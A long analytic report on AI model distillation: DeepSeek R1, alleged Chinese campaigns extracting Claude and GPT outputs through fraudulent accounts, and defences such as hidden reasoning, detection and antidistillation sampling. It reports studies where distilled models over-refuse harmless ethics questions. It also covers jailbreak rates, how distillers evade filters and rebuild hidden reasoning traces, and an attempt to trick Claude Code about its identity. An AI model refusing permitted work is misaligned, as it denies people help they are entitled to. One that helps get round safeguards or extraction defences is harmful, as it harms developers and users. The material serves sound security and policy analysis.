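According to OODA Loop, OpenAI told the Financial Times soon after the release that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. 404 Media quoted a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's outputs without authorisation. 404 Media also found the complaint ironic, given how OpenAI had gathered its own training data. On 29 January, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said OpenAI had evidence against DeepSeek. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) pointed to a clause in OpenAI's terms that forbids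 automated extraction of outputs, but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its evidence.

DeepSeek gave its account in a revised version of its paper and in documents that accompanied the peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports the company's statement that R1 did not learn by copying examples from other language models. This statement is easier to judge if R1's reinforcement learning, base model and fine-tuning data are considered separately.

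DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero, giving it no worked examples. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave attempt i a reward, rᵢ, mainly for a correct answer, and the training method compared it with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training then made the text of an attempt more likely if Aᵢ was positive and less likely if it was negative. The calculation of Aᵢ doesn't use any other model's answers. If four attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0 (ignoring a further reward for using the right format), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

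*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The model also began to write longer traces and revisit its own steps without being shown how. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek's own method produced most of R1's skill at mathematics. In any case, the company could hardly have copied o1's raw traces through an ordinary account, because OpenAI did not show them.

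DeepSeek writes that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. It denies adding such answers on purpose. It also says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, so any OpenAI answers in the training data would have come from earlier models.

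DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected o1's answers. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can develop reasoning without training on o1's answers, but it does not show how well R1-Zero would have done if its base model had not been trained on text from any OpenAI model.

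Unlike R1-Zero, R1 also learned from written examples. The first few thousand came from R1-Zero's traces, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote to be easier to read. Later examples included some of the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek's explanation about OpenAI text on web pages does not cover the source of that fine-tuning data. If the company deliberately used OpenAI's outputs, they are more likely to be in that data than in the reinforcement learning, and they would have affected R1's writing and general knowledge more than its mathematics.

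Outsiders could not settle the matter in 2025 because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, method and data samples but not the full training set, and OpenAI had published no account records. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method plausibly produces a result, but not who sent queries to an API. The US government made its own allegations about DeepSeek in 2026.

Both accounts are a problem for a strategy that relies on guarding weights. If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek had gained something valuable from the outputs of OpenAI's models. By DeepSeek's account, it started with a good base model and matched o1 in mathematics about four months after the first o1 release, without o1's weights or reasoning traces. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of R1's reasoning and fine-tuning stages at $294,000, excluding the base model.

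### What students keep of a teacher's safeguards

A distilled student does not automatically learn its teacher's refusals. DeepSeek took its reasoning samples from R1 before the final stage of training, which was partly meant to make the model less harmful. Students trained on those samples could not learn from them what the final stage added.

Some safeguards are separate from the model. DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of them on its own, and to 4.3% with a separate risk-control system. Someone who distils or downloads the model does not get that system.

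*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones. Distillation made the models better at protecting private information. In one type of attack, the distilled models leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. But they refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, while the ordinary models refused 0.52%. They also refused only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, which they could not reliably answer. Distillation could pass on the teacher's biases too.

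A student model may also learn to write what looks like careful deliberation without deliberating much. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. Whether it refused a harmful request depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, since the student imitates traces instead of discovering which reasoning works. The two models differ in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

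Deliberately teaching safety through distillation is difficult. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that attacks still often succeeded after researchers trained a model on a teacher's reasoning traces to make it safer. Many of these traces contained risky patterns, such as the teacher recognising a danger and then going into detail anyway. Filtering made most of these patterns less common, but the share of traces in which the teacher wavered over whether to comply rose from 33% to 66%. Removing every risky trace would have left only 6.6% of the data.

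*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training three small models on a teacher's refusals made jailbreaks more successful. Better-chosen data reduced the problem and made two of the three models somewhat safer than before, but all three still became worse at mathematics.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Training one of DeepSeek's distilled models on safety examples from a Qwen model improved its safety score by 25.3% but noticeably weakened its reasoning. When a model was trained on safe answers it had written itself, its reasoning stayed largely intact. A distiller can therefore add safeguards with only a modest loss of reasoning ability, but the early advisers were most worried about developers who would not want to add them.

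## Large-scale distillation by Chinese developers, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models but published no account records or numbers. A year later, American developers began to give more detail. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had used third-party routing services to get around its restrictions. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that Google found a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to draw out reasoning traces. Anthropic gave the fullest account on 23 February 2026.

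### Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges

Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and a reply) with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
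| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, made up less than 1%. Most of the traffic involved agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a long task.

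DeepSeek's requests show how varied distillation had become. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student is trained on the teacher's judgements instead of copying its text. Others asked for inoffensive versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid these subjects. A third group gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to it. This produces reasoning traces even when the model's own are hidden, though traces written with the answer already known tend to teach a student less.

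Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, in a later and more targeted phase of its campaign.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. To react that fast, MiniMax must have been following Anthropic's releases closely and must have automated most of the collection.

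All three got around Anthropic's refusal to sell in China by using resellers that hold large pools of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. It also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

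A developer is well placed to see such patterns, and matching the metadata to named employees would be strong evidence. But Anthropic did not publish the records, the dates of the campaigns or the versions of Claude involved. Outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic separated a distiller's requests from those of a reseller's other customers. This matters most for the 13 million requests attributed to MiniMax.

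Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, which Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In a letter to two senators, the company wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the count is right, the February disclosure had not discouraged large-scale distillation.

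### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies' joint advisory, the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

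The advisory covers more teacher and student models than Anthropic could see from its own systems. It links GPT-4o to Moonshot's Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, and several Claude and GPT models to the coding skills of StepFun's Step 4. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. They call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

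The evidence for the word "core" is weaker, because the agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows that a company wanted the outputs, but not how much worse its models would have been without them. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish, such as internal messages about how the companies used the data, but readers of the advisory cannot tell.

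Some details of the agencies' account also call for caution because they conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" existed by then.

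Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, so that version could have learned from Claude 3.7 but not from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. It released V3.1 in August and the final version of V3.2 in December, and V3.2 could have learned from every model on the list. The agencies may therefore have used "V3" for the whole series and combined that name with R1. Even then, their end date of mid-2025 is too early for three of the teacher models.

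This looks more like careless drafting than invention, and it does not undermine the claim that DeepSeek collected American outputs. But the list is of little use for working out how DeepSeek built the original R1, whose performance had caused the alarm. The list for Moonshot is odd for a different reason. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose outputs Moonshot could have trained on without using false accounts.

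The claim about Kimi K3 is also in dispute. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train it. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no impact as a teacher model. Fable was new in June 2026, and Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled it worldwide after the US government restricted it on 12 June. Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot could have collected some answers in that time and used them in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have built the model around them.

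### What SCSP and Reuters added

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published a report on distillation in October. Its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives headline figures of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. These figures come from Anthropic's two disclosures, so they don't independently confirm them. SCSP describes them as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified.

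SCSP is useful mainly for its caution in interpreting the numbers. It warns that using a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling, and that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a company's progress is its own and how much comes from distillation. In the benchmark data it charts, the Chinese models came closest to the American ones in January 2025 and had fallen further behind by November, which does not fit the idea that more distillation steadily closes the gap.

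Reuters gathered evidence independently of Anthropic by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published on 17 November. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers including some at the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem.

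The researchers described this work themselves, so there is little doubt that they did it. The documents also show distillation moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive query once and can then reuse the answer repeatedly.

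These published projects were mostly small, though, and many aimed to produce cheaper models for particular tasks. They do not show how much output from American models the companies used to train their flagship models. Reuters also found no government documents instructing companies to distil American models. Beijing encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing.

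### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless the day after it appeared. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory provided no evidence.

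The ministry had already countered in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In at least one clear case, the American developer Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, as the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines had a lawful way to learn from it.

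The ministry is therefore right that both countries use the technique, but its reply does not address the false accounts or the breach of the developers' terms. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to an American official quoted by AsiaOne. They made no concrete commitments.

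Critics in the West also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The settlement makes Anthropic less sympathetic but doesn't affect whether its account of the campaigns is accurate.

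### How much text 16 million exchanges could contain

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. Exchanges can range from a one-line reply to an hour of programming, so any estimate of the total tokens depends on a guess about their average length. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's Interconnects response to the February disclosure, uses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which suits long agentic tasks. About 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words, would suit a worked answer to a single question.

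The table assumes exactly 16 million exchanges, with every token counted as output at $15 per million, Moonshot's launch price for Kimi K3, and each token equal to four bytes of plain text. The training collection is a hypothetical 10 trillion tokens, in line with the "multi-trillion-word" collections that Helen Toner (2026) described in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member. The weight file is Kimi K3's, which is 1.56 terabytes.

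| | 2,000 tokens per exchange | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 32 billion | 160 billion | 400 billion |
| Cost | $480,000 | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| Size as text | 128 gigabytes | 640 gigabytes | 1,600 gigabytes |
| Share of the training collection | 0.3% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Size compared with the weight file | 8% | 41% | 103% |

The true cost could be higher or lower because resellers and bulk subscriptions change the price. In agentic work, many of the tokens are files and earlier steps that the customer sends in, which usually cost less than output and were not written by the teacher. On any of these assumptions, the bill is small for a developer. Even $6 million is little more than 1% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

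The amount of data is also small. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, each of the 24,000 accounts would have received about five megabytes of text, roughly the size of one or two phone photos. The limits on outgoing data that RAND proposed for protecting weights would not prevent this, because the answers are the product that customers pay to receive.

However, file size does not measure ability. A weight file is ready to run, while the same number of gigabytes of answers covers only what the distiller asked about and must still be used to train a student model.

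For fine-tuning, 32 billion tokens is a large amount, more than seven times the roughly 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Lambert compares the total with a 20-billion-token fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, and thinks expanding such a set tenfold would be quite reasonable. He therefore accepts that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns could have meaningfully improved those companies' models.

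CNAS divides Lambert's range of 150 to 400 billion tokens among the three companies and concludes that each share exceeds R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". But CNAS puts that set at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal share would be only 8 to 21 times as large. The shares were also far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set.

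Lambert expects so few exchanges to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That is probably right, though the number of examples does not reliably predict their effect. A thousand reasoning traces greatly improved a Qwen model in early 2025, but DeepSeek already had strong reasoning models of its own by 2026, so it had less to gain from a small collection.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

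An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. As CNAS explains, analysts have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and at full scale the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparisons of finished models are also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in science and programming and less well on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or that they concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

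CNAS nevertheless considers the evidence strong enough to act on. It argues that competent companies in a fierce market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by distilling if it did not benefit them. It quotes a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China's industry for producing expert training data is less developed, so Chinese developers may get such data from American models instead. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reaches a similar view from Chinese papers and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI.

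Developers' decision to run these campaigns is good evidence that distillation helps, but poor evidence that it is decisive, because the campaigns cost so little. A company might well spend a few million dollars on outputs for a modest improvement.

Sceptics base their case mainly on reinforcement learning, which by 2026 accounted for much of the difference between a base model and a leading one. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point and that the large gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts. According to the paper, another model's solutions are a poor substitute for those attempts because they consist of steps the student would rarely have taken by itself.

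The starting point does matter, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds once in a thousand tries, only about 1.6% of problems will produce a correct attempt to reinforce. If distilled examples first raise its success rate to one in ten, about 81% will. The Zyphra researcher accepts that distillation is an efficient way to get this initial boost, but notes that a developer can instead have its own model make many attempts and train on the best ones, which takes more computing power. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already shown that a model can begin reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces.

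On this view, the hard part is building a wide variety of practice tasks with reliable checks and making the system run efficiently. But a stronger model can help with this too. Anthropic reported that distillers asked Claude for tens of thousands of unique reinforcement learning tasks and also used it for grading. Lambert doubts that this made much difference in DeepSeek's case, because the samples were few and grading by another model is messy. Neither he nor the Zyphra researcher has seen what the larger campaigns collected, so it may still have helped those campaigns.

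Lambert reports that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student model worse, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. After the first fine-tuning, a developer still has to generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning before its model can compete with Kimi K3. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where it has little experience, such as research-level physics.

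Toner told the Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She thought they gained at least some benefit from it, but that it was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so quickly. In her view, other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important.

News from November 2026 offers a rough test of how developers fare with fewer outputs to distill. Z.AI missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one of the unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the same month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and credited its performance to a new design. The delay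 suggests that Z.AI had relied on distillation to some extent, though its engineers also seem able to make progress in other ways, given the release of GLM-5.4. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback of this kind that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

Most of the people making these arguments have something at stake. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion when it accused Alibaba, and that its head of policy asked Congress to respond with export controls on computing power. Such controls would weaken Anthropic's competitors. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that investors would mainly take the accusation as a reason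 to doubt the company's future profits. Anthropic therefore had a motive to stress the threat to the country, but no obvious motive to exaggerate how easily others could copy its product.

The sceptics also have interests at stake. Zyphra distils other companies' models, and Lambert's work on open models depends on synthetic data. He accepts in *The distillation panic*, published by Interconnects, that some Chinese developers abuse American APIs, but fears that the phrase "distillation attacks" will discredit a technique that academics and smaller companies need.

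The public evidence suggests that distillation saved several Chinese companies time and money, mainly in coding and agentic work, and probably helped MiniMax and Moonshot more than DeepSeek. It does not support the stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

### Why a distiller still needs chips

Anthropic uses its findings to defend export controls on advanced chips. It argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese developers as proof that the controls do not work, when that progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits both ordinary training and distillation.

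The teacher's computers generate the answers, but the distiller needs its own chips to train the student on them. This takes fairly little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used to process that token. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so one pass through 32 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on the distilled text would add about 0.2% to that total, or about 2% if the text came to 400 billion tokens.

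Developers use most of their chips for work that another model's outputs cannot replace: training the base model, generating the student model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, running experiments and serving customers. Toner told the senators that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of development, but not steal a whole model.

But distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because American data centres generate answers that the distiller's own machines would otherwise have to produce. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more computing power and thinks getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. So distillation weakens export controls, even though the controls limit how much a company can do with it.

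Epoch AI has tried to estimate the size of this advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, they improved in science about as much as if their original training had used several times as much computing power, and in mathematics as if it had used at least ten times as much. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation could shrink a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several, but probably not close it. If "several" means three, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could perform as though it had about a third. Epoch AI stresses that the evidence is patchy, and expects bigger savings for narrow skills.

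Chinese developers' plans suggest that they still depend heavily on hardware. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. New American restrictions on that access could also push Z.AI's delayed model into 2027.

Distillers also depend on which models developers choose to sell access to. Epoch AI points out that frontier developers could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. A rival would then have to wait for a wider release or develop the same abilities with its own chips and researchers.

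## Measures against distillation and how well they work

A developer can keep a model's weights private, but it has to send the model's answers to customers, and an answer good enough for a customer is usually good enough to train on. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks a model for a proof. A rival developer can ask for the same proof and train on it. If the model leaves out some of the steps, the proof becomes less useful to both the researcher and the rival.

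Developers have therefore tried to identify customers who are distilling their models, or to change the models' answers in ways that make them less useful for training a student model but affect human readers less. Both approaches make distillation harder, but determined distillers have found ways around most of these measures.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give customers a summary of a model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself, and leave the final answer unchanged. This withholds the text most valuable for training, but the summary still lists the main steps.

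Javaheri and colleagues tested how much a distiller could recover when a model hides its reasoning trace and shows only a summary and the final answer. They gave the summary and answer to a small, fairly weak model and asked it to write out the full working. This reconstruction did not have to match the hidden trace, as long as a student model could learn from it. They first used an open teacher model, whose real traces they could see. Straight after distillation, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student did worse with reconstructed traces than with real ones. After reinforcement learning, the gap on harder mathematics problems had essentially disappeared.

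Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results. There were no full traces to compare for Gemini Flash 3.6. The students were small and learned only mathematics, so the experiment does not show how much a frontier developer would gain. But the explanation does not depend on model size. The traces only have to help the student solve some problems it could not solve before, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more reliable.

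Summaries still make distillation somewhat harder, and they keep a model from revealing passwords or keys that appear in its reasoning. But they make it harder for honest users to check how the model reached its answer. Hiding the traces can also fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw that had let hidden reasoning move between models.

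Developers have also removed features that distillers could use. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many no longer return token probabilities, which help with both distillation and parameter extraction. Anthropic has removed an option that let customers write the opening words of Claude's answer.

### Detecting distillers

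A single distillation request can look ordinary, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The same request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest.

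CNAS sorts such clues into four kinds, and describes how distillers disguise each of them:

| Clue | Examples | Disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mass requests for reasoning, grading or training examples | Wording designed to get past automatic filters |
| Identity | Email address, payment card, age of account | Bought or false credentials |
| Network | Internet address, country | Resellers' servers in other places |
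| Behaviour | Volume, repeated templates, a sudden switch to a new model | Many accounts, mixed with ordinary customers' traffic |

The prompts are the hardest to disguise, because the model has to receive them to answer. But a developer may not see all of them. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the request to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass on requests under their own credentials and can spread them among several hosts. According to the agencies, distillers switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one.

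Javaheri and colleagues conclude from published reports that developers mostly detect distillation campaigns after they have ended. Even MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic caught while it was running, involved more than 13 million exchanges.

Stricter detection would also flag more honest customers. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, the number Anthropic disclosed in February. A detector that finds 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 21,600 distillers and 9,976 honest customers, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. The total number of accounts and the error rates are invented, but any developer looking for a small group among millions of customers has this problem.

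### Altering suspected distillers' answers

In September 2026 the three agencies recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies want developers to do this only when a request is very likely to be malicious, and without telling the user. The secrecy makes some sense, because a distiller who doesn't know the answers are slightly bad may waste weeks training on them, whereas one whose account is closed will open another.

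Source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in March 2026 and showed that the company could silently add descriptions of non-existent tools to a session. Libon and colleagues count this as a defence against distillation because a student model trained on the session would learn from false material.

However, a careful distiller can check the answers. The agencies warn that Chinese developers have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. A program can reject wrong solutions to mathematics and coding problems. *DistillGuard* (2026), a set of tests for defences that modify a model's outputs, also lists asking the same question several times and combining the answers.

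Alterations to essays or legal analysis are harder to detect, both for distillers and for honest users. In the example above, nearly 10,000 innocent customers would receive worse work without knowing why. A customer whose account is closed by mistake at least finds out and can appeal. Secret alteration is hard to justify unless the developer is almost certain that the customer is distilling the model.

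Altering answers does not protect every use of a teacher model either. Distillers also ask models to grade other models' work, and a grade contains little text to alter. *JudgeStealer* (2026) tested a defence that changes a model's output probabilities to make its judgements harder to copy, and concluded that it had little effect on the copying. In experiments with a small Qwen model, accuracy on three kinds of judging task fell by only 0.001 to 0.007.

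### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to protect answers without knowing which customers are distillers. It changes how the teacher chooses each token. Ordinarily, a model picks token x with a probability proportional to

exp( log p(x | c; θ_T) / τ )

Here c is the text so far, θ_T is the teacher's weights, p is the probability they give to x, and τ is the temperature. Antidistillation sampling adds a second term:

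exp( log p(x | c; θ_T) / τ + λ Δ̂(x) )

Δ̂(x) estimates how much worse a student would become by training on x, and λ sets how strongly that estimate affects the teacher's choice of tokens. The teacher is then more likely to pick tokens that seem plausible to a reader but make a student trained on them worse.

The developer does not have the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, with weights θ_P. Let ℓ(θ_P) be the stand-in's loss on a set of problems, so that a higher number means worse performance. One small training step on token x would change this loss by

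Δ(x) = ℓ( θ_P + η ∇log p(x | c; θ_P) ) − ℓ(θ_P)

where η is the size of the step and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Calculating this separately for every possible token would take far too long. But when η is very small, Δ(x)/η is close to the inner product of two gradients:

⟨ ∇ℓ(θ_P), ∇log p(x | c; θ_P) ⟩

An inner product measures how far two directions agree, and their order makes no difference. The developer can therefore turn the calculation around. Instead of training on each token to see whether the stand-in gets worse, it makes the stand-in slightly worse and sees which tokens become more likely:

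Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x | c; θ_P + ε∇ℓ(θ_P)) − log p(x | c; θ_P) ] / ε

Here ε is a very small number. The calculation takes only two runs of the stand-in for each position in the text and gives the value for all tokens at once.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, τ is 1, and λΔ̂ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The new weights are 0.6 × e^−0.5 = 0.364 and 0.4 × e^0.5 = 0.659, so the probabilities become about 36% and 64%. A nonsensical token with a probability of 0.01% would still almost never be chosen with the same +0.5 bonus, though a much larger λ could change that.

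Savani and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from different model families on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The teacher could still answer 70% correctly while producing traces that made the student perform worse than it did without distillation. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

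Even 70% is a large drop, because the same teacher scores about 87% without the defence. Some of the traces were also unpleasant to read. At roughly the 70% setting, the teacher responded to a question about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" and stating that its main role was to handle a kind of software request, before giving the correct answer, $1,200.

### Tests against a determined distiller

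The original experiment assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tried a student that estimates how useful each trace is and gives the useful ones more weight. It needs no further queries. They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the predictions of the teacher and a weaker stand-in student:

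p(x) ∝ p_teacher(x)^(1−γ) × p_stand-in(x)^γ

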